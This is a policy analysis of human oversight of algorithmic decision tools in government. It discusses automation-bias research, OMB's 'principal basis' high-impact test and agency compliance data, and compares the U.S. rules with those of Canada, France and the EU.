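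An official using a tool can make better decisions than one working alone and still be poor at catching the tool's errors. When critics ask whether reviewers catch those errors, agencies that defend human review often cite evidence that officials decide better with the tool than without it.

A trial with actual public officials also gives a reason to distrust staff satisfaction as evidence that a tool helps. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a language model that suggested follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits in Colorado. Eight state adjudicators worked through old claims, with the model in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 drafts. All eight said the model was useful. Half believed it saved time, but the average saving was a statistically insignificant four seconds. State quality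 reviewers, who did not know which drafts were written with the model, saw no overall difference in quality.

The questions the model drafted on its own looked better than those the agency had originally sent, though this is based on only 90 comparisons. An agency that had compared the tool with its old files and then asked staff for their opinions would have concluded that the tool worked. Two adjudicators said the model often suggested topics they would have missed, and their drafts improved, so it may have helped them. But drafting questions is different from judging a flag, and Magesh and colleagues did not test whether adjudicators would notice wrong suggestions planted among the model's.

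### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring a human in the process can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

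1. Governments want to use algorithms that they admit are sometimes wrong, biased or too rigid for individual cases, and they allow this on condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. People can't reliably do that job. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and are not much helped by training or explanations.
3. The condition therefore leaves the original problems in place.
4. It nevertheless reassures lawmakers and the public, and it lets agency leaders and vendors blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.
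5. Oversight rules therefore help to legitimise tools that agencies should have fixed or refused to buy.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Green points out that monitoring a tool can be harder than doing the original task. An agency typically buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's bad predictions.

His example for the fourth premise is a Detroit case in which police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The detectives had been careless, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to use a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

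He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult the COMPAS score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court was satisfied partly because Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. But a score that may never change a sentence is pointless, he argues, and if it may change one, the judge's discretion does not remove the worry about its accuracy. This argument is a little too simple, since a score could reasonably be one factor that decides a close case. Still, the court never explained how a judge would know when the score had too much influence.

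The strongest evidence against the second premise comes from another child-protection trial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of social workers could consult a score when deciding which families to investigate. The sample was 4,681. Teams had about five members and could choose whether to consult the score, which they did in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

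Children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score had less need to search old records and could focus more on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The researchers had to model that comparison because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

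Other evidence suggests that Green's second premise is too sweeping. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while many of the nine paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

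Green knew about the Allegheny study and treated it as an exception. The later trial is a second good exception. Both come from child protection, where experienced staff had information that the model lacked. They are enough to reject the general rule that people can't oversee algorithms, but they don't show that people can do so in an office nobody has studied, and the Los Angeles caseworkers are a reason not to assume it.

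The fourth premise has less support. Green shows that agencies cite human review when critics attack their tools, but it is harder to show that they would have dropped the tools if they couldn't cite it. His point about blame holds even if review works. A reviewer who catches nine bad flags out of ten can still be blamed for missing the tenth, while whoever bought a system that produces so many bad flags may never have to explain the purchase.

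His remedy is less radical than his argument. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and get public approval. Grimon and Mills produced the kind of evidence he asks for. The main drawback is delay, which harms people if the existing human decisions are poor.

### What a real review needs

The studies point to five conditions. The first is time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the experts accept bad advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. A manager can calculate whether reviewers have enough time. If Fox and Cavanaugh had split the 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled as DEI and spent 15 minutes on each, they would have needed more than three full working weeks. They had less than three weeks for the whole review.

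The reviewer also needs the full file. Allegheny's workers caught errors because they could look at records that contradicted the score. A reviewer who has only the summary given to the software can catch errors in how the software processed it but will miss anything the summary left out.

It is harder to show reviewers how the tool produced its output, because putting an explanation beside each result, the obvious method, has a poor record. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not correct the problem. According to Green, explanations can even make people trust a wrong answer more. Plain facts about the tool's testing and error rates may be more useful. In the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public received advice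 from a human or an AI. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, and responded more to how well tested and accurate the source was than to whether it was a machine. Their training may explain this, but the experiment did not test why. A reviewer should at least know what share of the tool's flags are wrong and which kinds of case it handles badly.

Officials need to be able to depart from the output in practice. Allegheny's workers set aside a third of the "mandatory" investigations, even though doing so required a supervisor's signature. But if overriding the output takes a form and a meeting while agreeing takes a click, a tired official will usually agree. Requiring a short reason for either choice would at least make the effort equal.

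Finally, the agency needs records of the tool's output, the official's view before seeing it (where the process allows), and her decision and reasons. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, calls for similar records of the outputs and how staff used them. It also warns that people may change how much they rely on a tool if its false positives increase, so the agency can't rely on one good trial at the start.

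An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Agencies could learn more by copying the Los Angeles experiment, giving reviewers some old cases with deliberately wrong flags and counting how many they catch. This would be safe because no real decision depends on it, though reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

### Applying the conditions to grants, prisons and crisis calls

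The NEH review failed on almost every count. At the Administration for Children and Families, program staff presumably have the full applications, but HHS has not said how long they get for the final check, whether they know the tools' error rates, or whether anyone reads a sample of the unflagged applications. Without such a sample, staff can protect an applicant from a mistaken flag but can't tell whether the tools apply the policy evenly.

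Federal prison staff can override a score, but mostly for reasons such as medical needs and bed space, so a high override rate would not show that anyone was checking the prediction. The staff who choose a person's first prison work largely from the same documents used to calculate the score. They can correct a wrongly entered conviction much more easily than a badly chosen weight. If BRAVO uses a newer model with unpublished weights, correcting errors will be even harder.

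REACH VET's clinicians can decide that someone on the list doesn't need a call, but reviewing the list won't help them find a veteran the model missed. Carey answers that the list is one of several ways to identify people at risk. That is the right answer as long as having the list doesn't lead to less use of the other ways.

A crisis-line responder speaks to every caller, so she could catch the software's misses as well as its false alarms. But she may relax when no flag appears. In the invented example, only about 1 unflagged call in 2,250 is an emergency, and after months of safe calls anyone would come to trust the absence of a flag. The VA could have her finish her own questions and record her rating before the software shows its estimate, unless waiting would be dangerous. There seems to be no published experiment in which crisis-line responders receive right and wrong flags, and the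 VA should run one with recorded or simulated calls before it shows scores to responders on real calls.

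## Which systems count as high-impact in the United States, and what follows

OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test an AI system, assess its effects and offer a way to appeal only if they classify the system as high-impact. For example, the VA must test its crisis-line software before using it only if it classifies the software as high-impact.

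### The "principal basis" test

OMB counts AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in one of six areas. These include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, and access to government programs. The effect can be on an organisation as well as a person, so AI could qualify if its output leads to a charity losing a grant.

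A system can count as high-impact even when a person makes the final decision. But OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in one of these areas without being high-impact, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. An agency can't avoid the label just by saying that an official reviews every flag, but it can claim that the official relies mainly on other information, and outsiders can rarely check that claim.

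OMB wrote "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. If a program officer rejects an application because of both an AI system's flag and a weak budget, the flag should count as a principal basis. People often change the phrase to "the principal basis" when they discuss the rule, but far fewer systems would meet that standard.

OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include assessing patients' risk in healthcare, producing risk assessments about individuals in law enforcement, and deciding requests for critical federal services or benefits. However, the list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and disputes are usually about whether a system meets that test.

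To rebut the presumption, an agency official sends a written explanation to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the official's decision and must show the explanation to OMB on request. Nobody outside the agency has to agree. The chief AI officer also has to promote AI within the agency, which is awkward to combine with reviewing these decisions.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular high-impact system. The officer must find in writing that applying the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

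### What agencies must do for a high-impact system

| Safeguard | What OMB requires |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan for reducing risks |
| Impact assessment | A written study of the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
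| Monitoring | Continued testing and periodic human review, where feasible |
| Training | Periodic training, specific to the system, for staff who act on its output |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe |
| Review and appeal | A timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Public feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, "where appropriate" |

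An agency that can't see a vendor's code still has to test the system, for example by sending it cases and examining the answers. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) could test its grant-screening system this way.

OMB sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't ask agencies for false-positive rates or thresholds. A prison score as weak as New Mexico's could arguably pass if someone had documented the results and an official had accepted the risk. The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the system. Agencies don't have to publish the assessment, but in the inventory they state whether they have completed one and describe the system's potential impacts.

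### What changed from the 2024 rules

The White House (2025) presented the new memorandum as removing "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and speeding up the adoption of AI. But OMB kept much of the old system, including chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes such memoranda as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into working procedures.

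OMB merged two earlier labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into one. It also changed the test for applying the label, though accounts of this differ. FedScoop reports that both administrations' definitions used the phrase "a principal basis", while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the 2024 test as whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Both are right, because the 2024 memorandum used "a principal basis" in its definitions and the looser "control or significantly influence" in its lists of uses presumed to qualify. A flag that sends a grant application for extra checks probably influences the outcome significantly, even if it isn't a principal basis for the final decision.

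The 2024 rules also required agencies to tell people about adverse decisions involving rights-impacting AI and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. In the new memorandum, OMB asks for notice and an opt-out only during pilots, and only "when possible". A veteran could therefore get more notice about the crisis-line software during a pilot than after full deployment.

### How fast the inventory grew

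The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, an increase over 2024 of either 70 or 105 percent in press reports, depending on which edition of the 2024 inventory they use. An early edition had 1,757 entries from 37 agencies, according to *Federal AI use cases double in 2024, new report shows*. By 23 January 2025 the total had risen to 2,133 from 41 agencies, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

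The 2025 total is 105 percent higher than the first 2024 figure, the comparison used in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and 69 percent higher than the second. The 69 percent increase is the better measure because the 105 percent increase counts 376 entries from the 2024 inventory as new in 2025.

Even 69 percent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that this was mainly because it reported its research projects more fully (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the increase is 51 percent. Many entries also describe systems that are only planned or that agencies have already retired.

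The number of entries with a risk label rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 175 of the 207 with a 2024 risk label had kept one. Nine of the 32 that lost it were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included a tool for triaging threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label. Agencies appear to have narrowed the category selectively rather than relabelled their uses wholesale, though Brookings could not match every entry.

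### How many high-impact systems report each safeguard

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register that AI Analytics built from OMB's data file, sorts agencies' answers for the 445 high-impact entries into categories. Its totals match other published counts, but agencies answered in their own words, so AI Analytics had to decide where each answer belonged.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
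|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

Many of the blanks are legitimate. Under OMB's reporting instructions, agencies have to answer these questions only for fully deployed high-impact systems and can leave them blank for projects still in development. The blanks therefore don't mean that seven in ten high-impact systems break the rules.

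The deployed systems are a fairer test, and Brookings found in April 2026 that more than 85 percent of them lacked some of the required information. Both counts probably miss a batch of answers that the VA added to its inventory that month. The figure for appeals is low even among the agencies that answered, at 16 of 128. Some said the law precludes an appeal.

### Why the label is common at the VA and rare at HHS

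The high-impact label covers 59 percent of the VA's entries, 36 percent of the Justice Department's and 23 percent of those at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). At HHS it covers two of 447. One is a planned identity check on adults who want to sponsor unaccompanied children, and the other is an identity-proofing tool at the agency that runs Medicare. HHS lists both as pre-deployment, although it also reports in the second entry that a contractor began using the tool in 2024. If the listed status is correct, no AI system in full use at HHS had to meet the safeguards when the department compiled its inventory.

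The VA's count of 215 systems labeled high-impact also overstates how many are subject to the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 174 high-impact VA tools in development or operation, and retired projects probably account for most of the difference. By April, only 90 were fully deployed.

HHS determined that another 13 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. One, built with Palantir, extracts information about parents from the notices that border officials send when a child has been separated from their parents. It had a safety label in 2024. HHS now says the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points", so its output is not a principal basis for a decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the margin for error is extremely small when children are separated from their parents. He questioned whether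 HHS was reading the definition faithfully or opportunistically, and complained that its justification was only two sentences long.

HHS has an argument, since staff had been tracking the information by hand, inconsistently, and a tool that copies a name from one field to another doesn't decide anything. But a caseworker who searches the extracted data won't find a parent whose name the tool missed. The department could support its position by reporting how often the tool omits information and whether staff still read the original notices.

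HHS changed its description of a related tool as well as the tool's classification. In 2024, the department said the tool would help recommend which reports about the safety of released children staff should read first. The similar 2025 entry lists only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If HHS did drop the ranking, the lower classification is easier to defend, because a ranking can delay help for a child even if a person eventually reads every report.

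The scholarship-essay tool that would do the "first cut at scoring" also had a risk label in 2024. HHS no longer lists it even as presumed high-impact. That is harder to justify if the score will determine which applicants' essays a person reads.

Across the government, 110 entries are in the "presumed but not" category. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the inventories, called the "principal basis" test extremely narrow. Friedler, who worked on the earlier policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

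Her question would be easier to answer, but it would also cover an office assistant that summarises a file for an official who then reads all of it. If agencies had to write a full impact assessment for every such use, they would probably write thousands of bad ones. A narrower addition would cover any output that determines which cases a person examines, or how soon. That would include CRANE-style triage and leave out most office chatbots.

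### Testing the grant screen, BRAVO and the crisis-line software

HHS does not label ACF's grant screen high-impact. The screen clearly concerns access to government programs, and it may also affect some applicants' free speech. Any disagreement would be over whether its flags are a "principal basis" for decisions, because the program office makes the final check. HHS may well be right if that office rejects many of the flags, but if the office almost always agrees, the flags are a principal basis whatever the official procedure. Outsiders can't tell without the rejection rate, but HHS should explain its decision not to apply the label more fully than it does in a spreadsheet entry.

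BRAVO appears to be labeled high-impact. FedScoop describes it and then introduces PATTERN as "another high-impact case". Sanders and Schneier write that, of their main examples, only the Justice Department's proposes to involve the public, and that the others don't have to because they aren't high-impact. The label fits, since a prediction of misconduct feeds into the security level, which determines how much liberty a prisoner has. Because it is unclear whether BRAVO is already running, it is also unclear whether the safeguards must be in place now or only before the bureau starts using it.

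The crisis-line project is not classified as high-impact, according to Sanders and Schneier. Yet its stated purpose is to identify imminent suicide risk, and OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes patient risk assessment. The VA could argue that responders would make the decisions or that the software would only evaluate past calls. The second argument is much stronger, because even if responders made the decisions, a live warning could easily be the main reason for sending the police to a caller's home.

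OMB's presumption covers "expected use" as well as current use, so the VA shouldn't wait until the software is ready before deciding whether it is high-impact. The software's present classification also looks odd given that the VA labelled a voice bot for its call centres high-impact.

The NEH review isn't covered by the inventory, which Brookings notes doesn't account for DOGE's use of AI. By any reasonable reading, ChatGPT's answers were a principal basis for many of the cancellations, because DOGE adopted the answers as its reasons. But a similar review at another agency could easily go unnoticed. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including summarising long reports and drafting documents. A high-impact use still needs its own entry, but someone at the agency first has to recognise that a question typed into an office chatbot counts as high-impact. At more than three-quarters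 of the largest federal agencies, at least 10,000 employees have such a chatbot, according to an OMB official.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. OMB's M-25-21 allows pilots and waivers but sets out no procedure for extensions. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

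The deadline produced some compliance. The VA filled in nine safeguard fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact systems. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet them, but did not name any.

Other agencies kept systems that had not met all the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring rules still in progress and the independent review incomplete. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact systems. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact system had not yet met every requirement.

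Agencies also removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Department of Energy took it off two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That may have been a correction, because a general office assistant isn't normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone. The department also had the only active waiver that FedScoop described, which exempted a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The department didn't consider the tool high-impact, so it needed no waiver.

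Justice, HHS and DHS were among the departments that had not posted an updated inventory when FedScoop checked. FedScoop reported that in the Justice Department's original 2025 inventory, none of the FBI's deployed high-impact systems had completed the required risk steps. Missing documentation doesn't prove that an agency did no testing, but OMB required agencies to document the safeguards by a deadline they had known about for a year.

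DHS published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes:

- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a licence-plate tool as a pilot, though it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard information.
- Customs and Border Protection took the high-impact label off a mobile identity tool without giving a reason, and erased safeguard answers it had already filled in.
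- DHS did explain why it had downgraded a visa database tool that uses facial recognition, calling it an advanced search function.
- ICE retired the "Hurricane Score", a rating from one to five of how likely a non-citizen was to abscond while awaiting a decision. It had used the score since 2019.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable.

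Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained that when DHS lowers its assessment of a system's risk, "the file gets thinner". The criticism is sound even if every downgrade was correct, because an agency that changes its mind about a system should have more to explain. The retirement of the Hurricane Score may have had little to do with the deadline. Wirtschafter guessed that the score had not helped ICE as the agency intended.

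DHS was working through a partial government shutdown when the deadline passed. Darrell West, another Brookings researcher, didn't accept this as an excuse because everyone had known the date in advance. A shutdown could reasonably delay an assessment, but it would be a poor reason to keep using the system without one.

### Sanders and Schneier's case for public comment

Sanders and Schneier think an agency could run any of the programs they describe responsibly, and they don't want the government to abandon these uses. They want federal and state governments to require impact assessments and public comment for sensitive uses. They cite Canada's published risk assessments and France's right to human review as models, but they also want agencies to respond substantively to comments before starting a program.

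OMB already requires an impact assessment for high-impact AI, so on that point the proposal would mainly help people affected by systems without that label. Public comment would be a bigger change. OMB now asks agencies to provide a way to give feedback "where appropriate", and its suggestions range from public hearings to a feedback sheet headed "Tell Us About Your Experience". An agency can offer such a sheet after it has bought the system and decided how to use it.

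Public comment would be most useful when people outside the agency know something it doesn't. Veterans could tell the VA whether they would still call a line that analysed their voices, and shelter directors could show ACF which ordinary phrases its screen was likely to flag. Comment would be less useful for finding technical faults, such as badly chosen weights in a prison score, unless the agency published its test results. The inventory now gives only a one-sentence description, and from that people can say little beyond whether the idea sounds alarming.

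The main drawback of requiring public comment is delay. If the requirement covered every AI use, agencies would spend months consulting people about uses such as meeting transcription. Starting with the 445 high-impact entries and the 110 that agencies exempted from the label would be more practical, and it would let outsiders contest the exemptions. In an emergency, an agency could begin a limited trial and take comments while it ran. That exception would need a firm end date, because agencies would otherwise use it the way ICE appears to have used the pilot category.

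### What federal watchdogs can enforce

OMB can require an agency to explain why it rejected the high-impact label, and can review the agency's compliance. But M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and OMB is also the office urging agencies to adopt AI faster.

Inspectors general can examine records the public can't see, including impact assessments, and publish their findings, but they can't order an agency to switch a system off. The VA's inspectors persuaded the department to promise better tracking of its chat tools' errors, though the target date was more than a year after the inspectors' first warning.

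GAO is similarly limited because agencies can reject its recommendations or carry them out slowly. In an audit under earlier rules, GAO found that 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, and that OMB had not yet produced required guidance. Carrying out a recommendation can take years. In February 2021, GAO recommended that the Bureau of Prisons plan how to analyse data on its staffing problems, and the Department of Justice still listed full implementation as a goal for fiscal year 2026.

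In a useful audit of the high-impact label, GAO would sample the 110 exempted uses, read the case files and count how often officials departed from the AI's output. It could then compare the "principal basis" explanations with what staff did. GAO could include ACF's grant screen in the same audit, although HHS has not labeled it high-impact.

Congress has stronger powers. It can demand documents, withhold money from a program, change the law or question officials in public, as senators did over the Veterans Crisis Line in June 2025. It has already made the inventory a legal requirement through the Advancing American AI Act. But the detailed safeguards for high-impact AI come from OMB's memorandum, and a later administration could replace them as easily as this one replaced the 2024 rules.

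## Rules in Canada, France, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the United States, an agency's duties under M-25-21 depend on whether its own officials consider AI a principal basis for a decision. Canada's rules apply if software helps with a decision at all, and France's apply if a decision about someone is based on an algorithm. Duties under the EU's AI Act depend mostly on what the software is for, while those under European and British data-protection law depend on how much a human contributed to the decision.

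### What Canada's directive covers

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, has required departments to comply with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making since April 2020. The directive covers systems that make or help an official make an administrative decision about a client, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even if a system only shows an officer a score or summary and the officer makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing, as HHS does, that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

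The software doesn't have to be AI either. Rules that people wrote count if they replace judgement, so Fox's keyword list would probably have counted. Checking that an applicant is at least 18 would not count if the regulations set that minimum age. Pilots count if they affect real clients.

The directive's main gaps are in its coverage. It applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the tax agency or the armed forces. It excludes national security systems, though under the guide, departments should still comply as far as they can. It also excludes systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. The psychological tools in *Ewert v. Canada* were all older than that, so a prisoner in Ewert's position would still have to rely on the prison statute.

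### How the Canadian impact assessment works

Before launching a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire and publish the results. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department is reducing the risk, worth up to 77. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, questions about data are worth up to 55 of the risk points, and questions about impact on people up to 52. The other 62 points cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

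The score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25 percent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, its risk score drops by 15 percent. That reduction would move a system with 95 risk points from 56 percent to 48 percent, and so from Level III to Level II.

Each level adds duties, and these are the main ones in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

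| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, if the client is refused | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
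| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring outcomes, consulting lawyers and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

Under this scoring, a system with the maximum points for its impact on people and its type of decision, but none for anything else, would reach only 36 percent, which is Level II. It would also get some points for its data, but it would need 27 more to reach Level III. The Secretariat tells officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it rewards a department with a lower score for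 not having found out the answer.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have required departments to test for accuracy as well as bias, record complaints and human overrides, and use those records to correct problems. In the United States, OMB does not require a record of overrides.

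### An assessment of employment insurance software

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how a department answers the assessment's questions. The department runs employment insurance, and new information about a claim often requires an officer to recalculate the benefit. These recalculations number about 300,000 a year, and rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff could then close the claims with no predicted change and concentrate on the rest.

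The system scored 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of those points were for data. The system got four points because the model would connect with other IT systems, and only one for its effect on claimants' economic interests, which the department rated "little to no impact". The department answered no when asked whether the clients were particularly vulnerable, although they had claimed unemployment benefits. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain why the effects on rights and on dignity would be small.

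The department states that its software correctly identifies unchanged claims 90 percent of the time, and that the worst error would be to close the claim of someone who was owed more. Taken literally, the 90 percent is the share of unchanged claims that the software finds, which does not measure how many underpaid people it misses. If the department meant that 90 percent of the closed claims needed no change, then one in ten did need one, though some of those claimants would have been overpaid and would gain from the mistake.

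The safeguards are random spot checks by staff and a full recalculation for anyone who asks about their file. But at Level I the department doesn't have to tell claimants about the system, so an underpaid person has little reason to ask. The department had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

A second assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, of what seems to be similar software, has a lower score (27) but a higher level (II). This may be because the total number of points available changed between versions of the questionnaire. Notice and peer review were compulsory for the software in the second assessment but not in the first.

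Still, outsiders can find all these weaknesses because the department had to publish its answers. Outsiders could not do the same for ACF's grant screen or BRAVO.

### Canada's AI register and the missing assessments

Canada published its first federal AI register on 28 November 2025, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Officials assembled it from existing documents, such as impact assessments and answers to questions in Parliament. The register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, and the government planned to consult the public on a better version in 2026, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

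In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register. Federal employees are the intended users of 86 percent of the systems, but a tool for employees can still have serious effects on the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system. Its entry has almost no information on how officers check its flags. About a quarter of all entries don't specify what data the system uses.

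Das and colleagues found few completed impact assessments among the entries. They also cite a count by the Starling Centre at Western University in Ontario, which found public assessments for only 4 percent of 303 automated government tools. The directive doesn't cover every tool, so a tool without a public assessment doesn't necessarily break the rules, but departments still have many missing assessments to explain.

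Chinook, a well-known tool that immigration officers use to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, isn't in the register under that name. The immigration department has said that Chinook doesn't use AI, which would explain its absence from an AI register. The directive covers more than AI, but it may not apply to Chinook either, because the tool dates from 2018.

The government enforces the rules itself. The Treasury Board can impose any measure the Financial Administration Act allows, but no outside regulator checks the assessment scores, and the official responsible for an assessment normally runs the programme that would use the software.

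### France's duty to tell people and explain

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 entitles the person affected to more information. When a public body bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the body must explain how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from. It must also give the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to that person's case. Public bodies with at least 50 staff must publish the main rules of the algorithms they use to make individual decisions.

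Officials can easily meet this standard with a weighted points system by listing the points, but they can't meet it with a language model. The NEH could have disclosed Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answer, but nobody could have told a grantee how much weight the word "Jewish" had carried. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council also ruled that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

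In France, someone who gets no explanation can complain to the commission on access to administrative documents, whose opinions aren't binding, and then go to an administrative court. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision that doesn't mention the algorithm has been void. This penalty is stronger than any in the Canadian directive, but an agency can avoid it by having an official make the final decision.

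Sanders and Schneier write that the French law arguably set the "international gold standard". The law's text meets that standard, but there seems to be no official count of how many decisions carry the notice, and the best-known dispute is discouraging. The national family benefits fund scores households to choose which ones its inspectors check. In 2023 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions of the model, which raised the scores of people with low incomes, among others. The fund refused to release the version then in use. In 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

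That case also exposes a gap in when the law applies. The score only selects a household for a check, and an inspector then decides whether to cut the benefit, so the fund can argue that the decision rests on the inspector's findings. Canada's guide addresses this problem by listing "launching an investigation into an individual's conduct" as an administrative decision. The French law also has exceptions for public security and the detection of offences, which could cover many prison and fraud scores.

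### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists purposes that make a system high-risk. These include classifying emergency calls, helping to dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and helping to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Canada's employment insurance model, which is Level I under Canadian rules, would probably be high-risk in the EU.

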